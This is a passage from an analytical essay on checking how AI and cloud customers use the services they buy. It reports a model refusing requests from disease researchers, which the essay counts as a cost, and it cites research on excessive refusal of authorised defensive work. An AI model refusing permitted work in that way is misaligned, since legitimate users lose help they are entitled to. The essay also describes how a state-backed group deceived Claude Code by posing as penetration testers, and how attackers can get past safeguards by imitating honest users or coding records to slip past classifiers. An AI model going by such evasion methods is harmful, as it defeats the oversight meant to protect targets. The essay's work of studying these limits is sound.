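Microsoft also investigated whether staff at its Israeli subsidiary had told headquarters enough about how the military was using Azure. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, as reportedly did several managers. The second review ended the following month. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that its conclusions matched those of September and that neither Microsoft nor Covington had ever looked at the military's data. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs deals with security agencies, closer attention to political changes in the countries where it works, and an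 anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These measures may well reveal problems earlier, but they depend on what customers disclose and what employees notice.

There were reasons for Microsoft not to open the files. Hospitals and banks use the same kind of storage, and many would leave if a newspaper allegation were enough for Microsoft's staff to read their records. A reviewer who played the recordings would also have been listening to Palestinians' private calls. If the files had been on sealed hardware that hides content from the cloud operator, Microsoft could not have looked at them at all.

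### What a provider can learn without reading content

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about its customers without reading their files. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the records that providers keep, using public documents and interviews with companies. It focuses mainly on customers that train or run very large AI models.

| Information | What it can reveal |
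|---|---|
| Names, payment details and login locations | Who the customer is, unless it disguises itself |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer can have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether a large job is probably training or inference |
| The customer's code and data | Which model is running or what data trained it, but providers normally cannot inspect this |

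The provider can work out the second row by multiplication. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days and each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the customer can perform at most about 10<sup>25</sup> operations on them, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The customer might perform fewer, or divide them among several models. The rental records are also very hard to falsify, because the provider uses them to calculate the bill.

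Telling training from inference takes more work. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world, whereas inference has to receive prompts and send back answers. In one set of more than 3,000 jobs, software using only technical measurements distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that real data centres are more varied and that some customers would disguise their work. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

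### The case for customer checks

Egan and Heim want providers to use information of this kind in a "know your customer" scheme, modelled on banks' identity checks. When they wrote in 2023, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China but did not require American cloud companies to verify who was renting the same chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them over the internet.

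Egan and Heim propose that providers verify the identity of any customer whose computing exceeds a set threshold, keep records, and report customers that match the government's description of a high-risk organisation. The government could then refuse access to particular customers without banning a whole country. Most users would fall below the threshold and notice nothing. Egan and Heim argue that the scheme needs no sacrifice of privacy, since providers already know how much computing each customer uses.

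Heim and colleagues propose that providers also check what customers say about their work and cut off customers who break the rules. For the largest customers, they suggest the more thorough checks that banks use to find out who really owns a company. They also warn that a customer could split a large job among several providers, as money launderers split a payment to stay below a reporting limit, so providers would need common standards for sharing information.

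The US government took limited steps to oversee foreign cloud customers. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed checking their identities. A 2023 executive order also required providers to report when foreign customers trained very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

There is a strong case for using these checks to find undeclared developers of large models. They rely mostly on existing records and would make it harder to train a leading model in secret. However, Egan and Heim limit their proposal to model development and leave large-scale inference for later work.

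### Where the records stop

An identity check would not have helped Microsoft, which knew who its customer was but lacked reliable information about how the customer used Azure. According to +972 Magazine, the head of Unit 8200 had met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021, and Microsoft's engineers then worked with the unit almost daily. In the Llama case, the researchers had published their names and purpose, but Meta had no account to close.

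Volume is also ambiguous. A city with 1,300 security cameras would fill about 11,500 terabytes if it kept a year of video at one gigabyte an hour. The figure is much more informative to somebody who knows that the files are phone calls. If 200 million hours of calls all came from 50,000 suspects, each person would account for 4,000 hours, or more than five months of nonstop talking, so the unit would almost certainly have been recording far more people than that. But the storage bill does not show that the files are phone calls. Even with that information, the volume could suggest mass collection but would not show whether officers used the calls to stop attacks or to justify arrests.

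The two laboratories present a harder case, because a cloud provider would see two AI companies running the same model. The timing of their requests may not distinguish them. Programmers might send most of their requests during office hours and the ministry might send steady batches through the night, but a company that translates old documents could also send batches overnight. The provider may not know about the ministry, since its customer is the laboratory. Identifying the laboratory's owner would not reveal the ministry, because the ministry can buy the service without owning the laboratory.

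Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they intend to do with the hardware and then comparing the declaration with the technical records. This could expose a customer that claims to be training several small models but is training one large one. If a laboratory declares that it offers coding help, however, the provider can confirm from the records only that the laboratory is running inference on about the expected scale. The provider would have to look at the prompts to check that the inference is for coding help, or else rely on what the laboratory has promised in its contract.

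## Military contracts for AI models in 2026

Anthropic had a contractual promise of this kind from the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025. The department could use Anthropic's Claude models for a wide range of military work, with two exceptions. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic drop both. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of military business. Both sides accepted that Anthropic had no direct way to see whether the department was keeping the promise.

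### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov. The usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

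Anthropic's commercial models run with software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a program that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The California court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". A memo of 9 January 2026 extended the demand to other suppliers. According to AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, the memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

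In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that he thought "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a picture of each person's life across a whole population. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because of concerns about their reliability. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

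*Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would accept only the limits in US law. The open disagreement was therefore about who could set the limits.

### Two designations and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets his department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

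Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system. The department had argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but it backed away from this claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to delivered models. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also noted that on 4 March, two days after writing the department's risk assessment, under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

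On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in that case covers risks from "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, and that the designation responded to the contract term Anthropic had refused, not to the company's public statements.

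Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind the majority's decision. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The Department of War feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought FASCSA required malicious intent too.

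The California order makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. The refusals were apparently those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second piece of evidence probably refers to a conversation with a contractor in which an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Still, the refusals did happen, and software that refuses requests from disease researchers could also refuse requests from soldiers.

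On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Going into December, an injunction blocked the first designation, while the second remained in force. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating the second as binding.

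Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The ban he describes is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

### OpenAI's agreement

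OpenAI announced its own deal with the department a few hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* that the department had accepted conditions "functionally identical" to those it had refused Anthropic.

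The published wording doesn't support that. It lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the phrase Anthropic rejected. It then says the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause prohibits nothing where none of these requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. However, the published extract gives a date for only one weapons directive.

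The surveillance terms became stronger on 2 March, when the two sides added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text also bars deliberate tracking with personal data that the government has bought, the practice Amodei had singled out. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make a breach depend on the user's purpose. An analyst who reads Americans' records while looking for a foreign spy breaks the rule if the search is an excuse to read them, but not if the analyst simply comes across them.

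The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This is probably the easiest term to check, since it depends on who has an account, not on what they intend to do with it.

OpenAI's main argument for its deal over Anthropic's is that it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed" through cloud-only deployment, safety software that it controls, and staff with security clearance. Amodei called the safety software "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, so his opinion isn't conclusive.

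### Deployment only in the cloud

Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run on cloud servers, not on drones or other equipment in the field. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it knows about every copy the department runs and can update the software around each one. Anthropic could do neither with Claude Gov. OpenAI's arrangement largely meets the first of Scher and Thiergart's two conditions for checking inference, at least for its own models.

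OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio. But a drone with a working connection could send pictures to a distant server and receive a target in return, without anyone approving the choice. The delay might make this impractical for some weapons but not others. Cloud deployment makes a forbidden use harder, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen".

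It does even less about surveillance, which an analyst can do from an office with a good internet connection. Microsoft stored an Israeli intelligence unit's files in its own data centres but learned what they were from a newspaper.

The department also has other suppliers. On 23 February Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for "all lawful uses". Even if OpenAI's checks worked perfectly, a unit could use Grok for a job that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI could then truthfully report that its models had not been used for domestic surveillance, while the department used another model for it.

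### What a classifier sees

OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers that flag prompts and answers that seem to break a rule. Suppose one of these classifiers is very good and reads every prompt, attached record and answer.

An analyst at a military command uploads 2,000 phone records and asks for a summary of who regularly contacts whom. The classifier receives the numbers, the call times and the request. If the prompt adds that the callers all attended a protest in Ohio, the classifier should flag the request. It could catch careless or open violations like this one, which is more than Anthropic could do with Claude Gov.

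Now suppose the records are all calls between a foreign diplomat in Washington and 200 people who live in the United States. One analyst wants to find out whether the diplomat is trying to buy military secrets, which is ordinary counterintelligence work. Another has noticed that many of the 200 belong to a group that criticises the president, and wants to know which of them organise it. Both upload the same records, type the same request and receive the same summary.

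The limit derived earlier for training runs also applies here, because the classifier cannot distinguish between the two requests. A classifier that always allows the first analyst's request will also always allow the second's. Blocking both would deprive the department of a legitimate tool and give it another example of a vendor obstructing its work.

Most of the facts that would distinguish the two analysts are missing from the prompt, including how the department obtained the records and what it will do with the summary. The prompt may not even show which of the 200 people the rule protects, because the legal term "U.S. persons" covers citizens and permanent residents, and a phone number reveals neither status. American law also permits surveillance of a citizen in some cases, such as when a court finds probable cause to believe the person is working for a foreign power. The classifier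 could require the number of the court order, but the department's word would be the only evidence that the order existed and covered these records.

An analyst could also remove the clues by replacing each name and number with a code before uploading the records. The department could then match the codes to people on its own computers.

Counting phone numbers in the department's prompts might work better than reading the prompts, because mass surveillance is partly a matter of quantity. OpenAI could count the different American phone numbers that appear each month and investigate any total above an agreed limit. Cloud deployment makes this proxy rule possible. The rule would miss coded records and jobs that the department had split between suppliers. It would also flag harmless large-scale work, such as a search for fraud in the department's own payroll, but an investigator could clear up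 such false alarms quite quickly.

### Cleared staff

OpenAI says that engineers with security clearance will help the department use its models, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". This may be the strongest of the three checks, because people can ask what a summary is for. An engineer who works next to an intelligence team for six months may learn more about its purposes than any classifier could reveal.

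But OpenAI may get far more alarms than it can investigate. As an invented example, suppose analysts make 100,000 requests a month, 100 of which serve domestic surveillance. A classifier that flags 90% of the bad requests and 5% of the others would raise 5,085 alarms, of which 90 would be correct. Ten investigators would each have to resolve about 24 alarms every working day, and each one could mean questioning a busy analyst who resents it. Even a much better classifier would leave the staff with many innocent cases.

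A clearance also doesn't entitle anyone to see a particular secret. The department decides who needs to know about each operation, so it can keep OpenAI's staff away from the work that most needs checking. OpenAI has not said how many people it will send, or whether they may read prompts or stop a use they think is forbidden. If they did find a violation, the law on classified information would prohibit them from describing it publicly.

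They could tell their employer, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. That would be risky after what happened to Anthropic. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's questions about the use of its technology as one reason to consider the company a risk, and the appeals court accepted a version of the same complaint. A supplier that wants to keep working with the department therefore has a strong reason to limit its questions about how its technology is used.

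### A company that supervises the state

Under most plans for verifying AI, a government checks on a company or another government. Here a private supplier would check on the state, and the department has serious objections to that. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

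Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of an important system. A commander has to know in advance whether the software will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer would understandably find that unacceptable.

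A company that read every military prompt would hold a record of what the armed forces were planning, and foreign spies would try hard to steal it. Its staff would also see the private records of the Americans the check was meant to protect. A right to refuse would belong to every supplier, including those whose owners have worse judgment or stronger political ambitions than Anthropic's.

Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin likewise found that the department was free to choose another vendor, but objected to the punishment that accompanied the choice.

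The department's position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published terms, though. Michael warned that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior during a war, which Anthropic turned out to be unable to do. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety software around its models and retains "full control" over it. Either the department trusts OpenAI with a power it called dangerous for Anthropic to have, or OpenAI has less control in practice than its announcement suggests.

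A limit that nobody can check is only a promise, and "all lawful uses" is especially hard to check because the government can interpret the law in secret. For years the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans with the approval of a court that sat in secret, and officials considered the programme lawful throughout. The public found out through a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

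A written promise still has some value, because it gives a department lawyer a reason to refuse a prohibited use and gives an employee a clear breach to report. The department's effort to remove Anthropic's two limits suggests that its officials expected them to matter. But someone outside the department could not tell whether it was keeping the promise.

OpenAI's published terms do not assign an outside body to check compliance. They mention a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, but OpenAI describes it as a forum for discussion. The department's inspector general and the intelligence committees in Congress are better placed to check, because they can demand files that a supplier would never see. But the secretary can halt an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress why. The intelligence committees knew about the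 NSA's phone records programme long before the public did, and the programme continued. Sealed hardware could show these overseers which software the department had run, but not why an analyst had run it.

The model's logs would therefore do little to help an inspector tell the two analysts apart. She would do better to ask each of them for the case file that led to the request. The first analyst would be able to show her an investigation into the diplomat, but the second might have opened one too.

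## Customers who state their purpose

An inspector can ask an analyst for a case file, but an AI company usually has only what its customers type. In 2025, spies told Anthropic's Claude model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing computer defences. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

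The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

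Anthropic detected the group in mid-September because its activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days the company closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models.

Many other customers could have made the same claim truthfully. Companies often pay outsiders to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. A tester and a spy may want the same explanation of the same fault in a server. Only the tester has the owner's permission, and that permission is usually in a contract that the model never receives.

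### Context outside the prompt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general version of this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to recognise misuse.

Their main example is phishing, in which an email is meant to get its reader to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent project deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write emails, which would also make it useless to marketing departments. Homework presents a similar problem, because a model has no information about whether a teacher set the question.

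Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, an email scanner can check the link in a message as well as the text, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their essay originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Many developers handle this by having their models refuse to generate any nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

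Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless.

Models have changed since this exchange. An agent such as Claude Code, which can carry out a long job with little supervision, has much more evidence of what its user is doing than a chatbot that writes one email. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weaker when applied to some kinds of misuse. But an agent that examined every file on a server would not normally find a record of the owner's permission there, and a user who lies about having permission can forge one.

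### Value to users and value to attackers

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) formulates this problem mathematically, as the question of how much help must reach attackers if a model is to remain useful to everyone else.

Suppose a user asks the model to analyse a fault in some software. The model has a menu of possible answers, and each answer a has two values between 0 and 1:

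- u(a) is its legitimate value, meaning how much it helps somebody who is doing the authorised job described in the request.
- v(a) is its attacker value, meaning how much the same answer helps somebody who puts it to the most useful malicious purpose.

These values measure the amount of help, not the chance of an attack or the damage it would do. The paper describes a menu like the one below, but the numbers here are invented.

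| Answer | Legitimate value | Attacker value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation advice that does not reveal how to exploit the fault | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Root-cause analysis, without a working attack | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Full answer, including a working attack | 1 | 0.95 |

A safeguard is whatever decides which answer the user gets, including the model's training, any filters and any follow-up questions. It may involve chance, so let μ(a) be the probability that it releases answer a. If the company wants legitimate users to receive an average value of at least q, the floor on attacker value is

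**Γ(q) = the minimum of Σ μ(a)v(a), over every μ for which Σ μ(a)u(a) ≥ q**

Γ(q) is the least help an attacker can get from any mix of answers worth at least q to legitimate users.

When q = 0.7, attackers get 0.35 if the company always releases the root-cause analysis. If it gives the full answer 70% of the time and refuses otherwise, legitimate users still get 0.7, but attackers get 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. An even mix of mitigation advice and full answers gives attackers 0.525. No other mix that gives legitimate users 0.7 gives attackers less than 0.35, so Γ(0.7) = 0.35. This floor rises quickly as the model becomes more useful, from 0.1 at q = 0.4 to 0.95 at q = 1.

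### Why more questions do not help

A safeguard might seem able to beat this floor by questioning users and giving better answers to the ones who seem honest. The paper's main theorem rules this out if attackers can copy what honest users say. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any safeguard that gives legitimate users an average value of at least q. Across all their conversations, it releases each answer with some overall probability. Call this mix of answers μ.
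2. Since μ is worth at least q to legitimate users, the definition of Γ(q) means that it is worth at least Γ(q) to an attacker who receives it.
3. An attacker can make the same request, claim the same purpose and reply to every follow-up question as a legitimate user would. The safeguard then faces the same conversations with the same probabilities, so it releases the same mix μ. The attacker gets at least Γ(q).
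4. The company can limit attackers to exactly Γ(q) by ignoring the conversation and always using the best mix. The lowest guarantee it can give is therefore Γ(q).

The third step uses the same reasoning as the limit on tests of a training run, and it holds no matter how many questions the safeguard includes.

If every useful answer has some malicious use, the floor is above zero whenever q is. The paper calls this the dual-use condition. In the table, each useful answer is worth at least a quarter as much to an attacker as to a legitimate user, so Γ(q) is at least 0.25q. Many requests don't meet the condition, such as a programmer's request to change the colour of a button, where the answer is of no use to any attacker.

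For requests that do meet it, a company must give up one of three things. It can refuse everybody and lose the model's usefulness. It can send everybody the root-cause analysis and accept that attackers get 0.35. Or it can end open access by requiring a credential that attackers cannot get.

Better training can lower the floor by adding to the menu. Suppose a developer trains the model to write a patch worth 0.7 to a legitimate user and 0.2 to an attacker. Γ(0.7) then falls to 0.2, although nobody has learned anything about the user's purpose. This supports O'Keefe, because the menu depends on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the remaining 0.2, because the model cannot be used to identify which users will misuse the patch.

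Splitting a task across several sessions doesn't reduce the total either. The floors for the sessions add up, even if the safeguard remembers earlier sessions, unless that history contains something attackers cannot copy. An attacker who needs only one success can also keep trying. If each attempt has at least a 5% chance of success after all earlier ones have failed, 50 attempts give at least a 92% chance of one or more successes.

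### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns the worst case, in which an attacker knows how the safeguard works and imitates a legitimate user perfectly. Many real attackers are careless, and some state their aims openly. A filter that catches these attackers is worth having even if it can't stop a skilled one.

If attackers imitate legitimate users imperfectly, their guaranteed minimum falls by at most τ, the total variation distance between their conversations and legitimate ones. They still get at least Γ(q) − τ, which is 0.25 when Γ(q) = 0.35 and τ = 0.1. If a safeguard asks ten questions and an attacker's reply to each is within 0.01 of a legitimate user's, the distances add up to at most 0.1, so the full interview lowers the minimum by at most 0.1.

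Whether an attacker can copy the evidence also depends on the attacker's resources. A safeguard that checks for six months of ordinary work on a company's code might stop a petty criminal, but a state intelligence service could have enough staff and money to fake all of it.

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* cites the 2025 espionage campaign as evidence that attackers copy honest users' claims. It also cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose attacks, designed after studying each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve recent defences. Those results show how badly defences can fail against someone who understands them, but they don't show that the attacks looked just like legitimate requests, which the theorem requires. Applying the theorem to a particular product would require measuring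 τ for its safeguards and the two values of each answer on its menu.

The theorem also applies only when users reach the model through the company's service, because users who can download the weights can change the menu themselves.

Stricter refusals also have a downside. The paper cites *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell and colleagues, 2026), which found elevated refusal rates for authorised defensive work. In the theorem's terms, such refusals reduce q for people who protect computer systems.

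### What a credential must achieve

A company can get below Γ(q) only with evidence that attackers cannot freely copy and that helps predict how the user will use the answer. The paper calls a source of such evidence a trusted credential.

How well a credential alone can separate legitimate users from attackers depends on d, the total variation distance between the distributions of credentials that the two groups present. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of legitimate uses and the share of malicious uses that a test classifies correctly. The best possible test has a balanced accuracy of (1 + d)/2. For a useless credential, d is 0, so even the best test scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

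Now let β be the highest attacker value that the company will accept. If attackers can copy everything except the credential, the company needs

**β + d ≥ Γ(q)**

The credential can make the attackers' mix of answers differ from the legitimate users' mix by at most d, and no answer is worth more than 1 to an attacker, so the credential can reduce attacker value by at most d. In the example, limiting attackers to 0.05 when the floor is 0.35 requires d to be at least 0.30, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65.

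Meeting this condition does not guarantee success. Suppose 65% of legitimate users have a certificate and 35% of attackers get one, which gives a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.65. Under the best rule, people without the certificate get mitigation advice, and people with it get a mix of root-cause analyses and full answers. Legitimate users still get 0.7 on average, but attackers get about 0.30, hardly less than without the certificate.

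If every legitimate user had the certificate, the company could refuse everyone else and send certificate holders the root-cause analysis. Attackers would then stay within 0.05 only if at most one in seven of them had the certificate, a balanced accuracy of about 93%.

Reducing attacker value to zero is harder still. Every useful answer helps attackers at least a little, so the company would have to refuse anyone whose credential an attacker might also have. All the legitimate value would then come from users with credentials that no attacker can obtain. The best answer is worth 1, so these users would have to account for at least 70% of legitimate use for its average value to reach 0.7.

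That seems out of reach, because some attackers obtained their credentials honestly. For example, an employee could pass every check and later decide to rob a client.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Wybitul proposes that AI companies give dual-use answers only to verified users. Specialists would face fewer refusals, and companies would not have to offer the same answers to everyone. The theorem supports this approach but not the title's claim that it will solve the dilemma, because a credential with a realistic number of bad holders only reduces the problem.

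OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving its most capable model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced plans to expand a verification programme for other defenders.

By early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and is only for organisations, each with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 who test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

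OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. OpenAI accepts individuals only for Daybreak Blue, which is for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Approved organisations can use Daybreak Red for advanced security assessments. In both companies' programmes, approval reduces refusals but doesn't remove every safeguard.

The companies ask for several kinds of evidence, and each answers a different question.

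| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and selfie | Which person applied | What that person will do |
| Physical security key | That whoever signs in has the registered key | Whether that person is the applicant, and what the session is for |
| Security certification or past test report | That the applicant can do the work | Whether the next job is legal |
| Promise to get permission before each test | That the organisation accepts the rule | Whether the owner of a particular system agreed |

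The security key comes closest to evidence that nobody can copy. OpenAI requires individual members to register a small device that holds a secret sign-in code. The code must never leave the device, and the device must send OpenAI a signed statement of which model of security key it is. This makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account remotely, but it doesn't show whether a member who signs in with her own key will then attack somebody.

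Identity checks can also fail for ordinary technical reasons. OpenAI says it fixed a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners then had to reapply.

For organisations, the evidence is closer to actual use. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm may have to supply a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Most criminals would struggle to produce all of this, but a state intelligence service willing to wait a year could build a genuine company with a genuine record.

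Replacing open access with these checks also excludes some legitimate users. A gifted independent researcher can't apply for either company's offensive tier, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

### What applicants reveal

Both programmes collect more personal information than an ordinary subscription. Individual applicants to OpenAI's programme go through government ID and "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, and requires all applicants to describe their security work.

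Persona, an identity-checking company, handles the documents for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's facial geometry and compares it with the photograph on the ID. Anthropic says Persona keeps the images and may use them only to verify identities and improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic staff can view the records when they need to, for example to review an appeal.

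Some people will distrust the identity checker more than the AI company. The Next Web reports that the chat service Discord chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026, then reversed the decision after users objected to giving the firm their government IDs. Founders Fund, a venture firm that backs Persona, also has a stake in Anthropic.

When Anthropic needs to know only that a user is an adult, it can use a check that discloses less, run by a company called Yoti. The user can take a selfie, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" proof from Yoti's app. Anthropic says that it receives only a pass or a fail and that Yoti deletes the personal data after the check.

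The cybersecurity programme requires more than a minimum age, so passing an age check would not be enough. Anthropic still doesn't need a tester's date of birth or home address to know that she is qualified. A digital licence could in principle omit them, but Anthropic does not accept digital or mobile IDs for identity verification.

### Anonymous credentials

Cryptographers have a more general way to prove a qualification without revealing a name. Suppose a professional body checks a tester's passport and exam results. Her device then chooses a secret number, and the body signs a commitment to that number without seeing the number itself. When she uses an AI model, her device sends a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a number whose commitment the body signed. The AI company learns that the user is an approved tester, but not which one.

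*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* cites several privacy-preserving designs. Privacy Pass (Davidson and colleagues, 2018) gives users tokens that show they passed an earlier check, without linking the two visits. Personhood credentials (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) would let users prove they are real people without saying who they are. Zk-promises (Shih and colleagues, 2025) lets a service ban or penalise an anonymous user after a violation, without learning the user's name.

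Such a system would keep passports and selfies away from the AI company, but the professional body would still have to see them. It would protect users best if the body had approved many people. Only a dozen people might hold a credential for testing a small country's power grid, and the code or server names in a prompt could identify the tester anyway.

Anonymity also makes misuse harder to notice. Anthropic caught the espionage group because of its sustained activity, which could be missed if nobody could link one session to the next. The professional body could limit each holder to a fixed number of sessions a day. That would slow an attacker but also inconvenience honest testers, whose work often involves thousands of requests.

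A customer who has shown her passport also has more to lose by misusing a model. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution might deter misuse. Anonymous credentials can preserve the risk of losing an account, but they preserve the risk of prosecution only if a court can order somebody to reveal the holder's name. Users would then have to trust whoever could reveal it.

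These are reasons to choose the design carefully, and the gain in privacy could still be large. But an anonymous credential hides information about the user and adds none about how they will use the model. At best, it is as good a predictor of misuse as the checks it is based on.

### A qualified tester with two jobs

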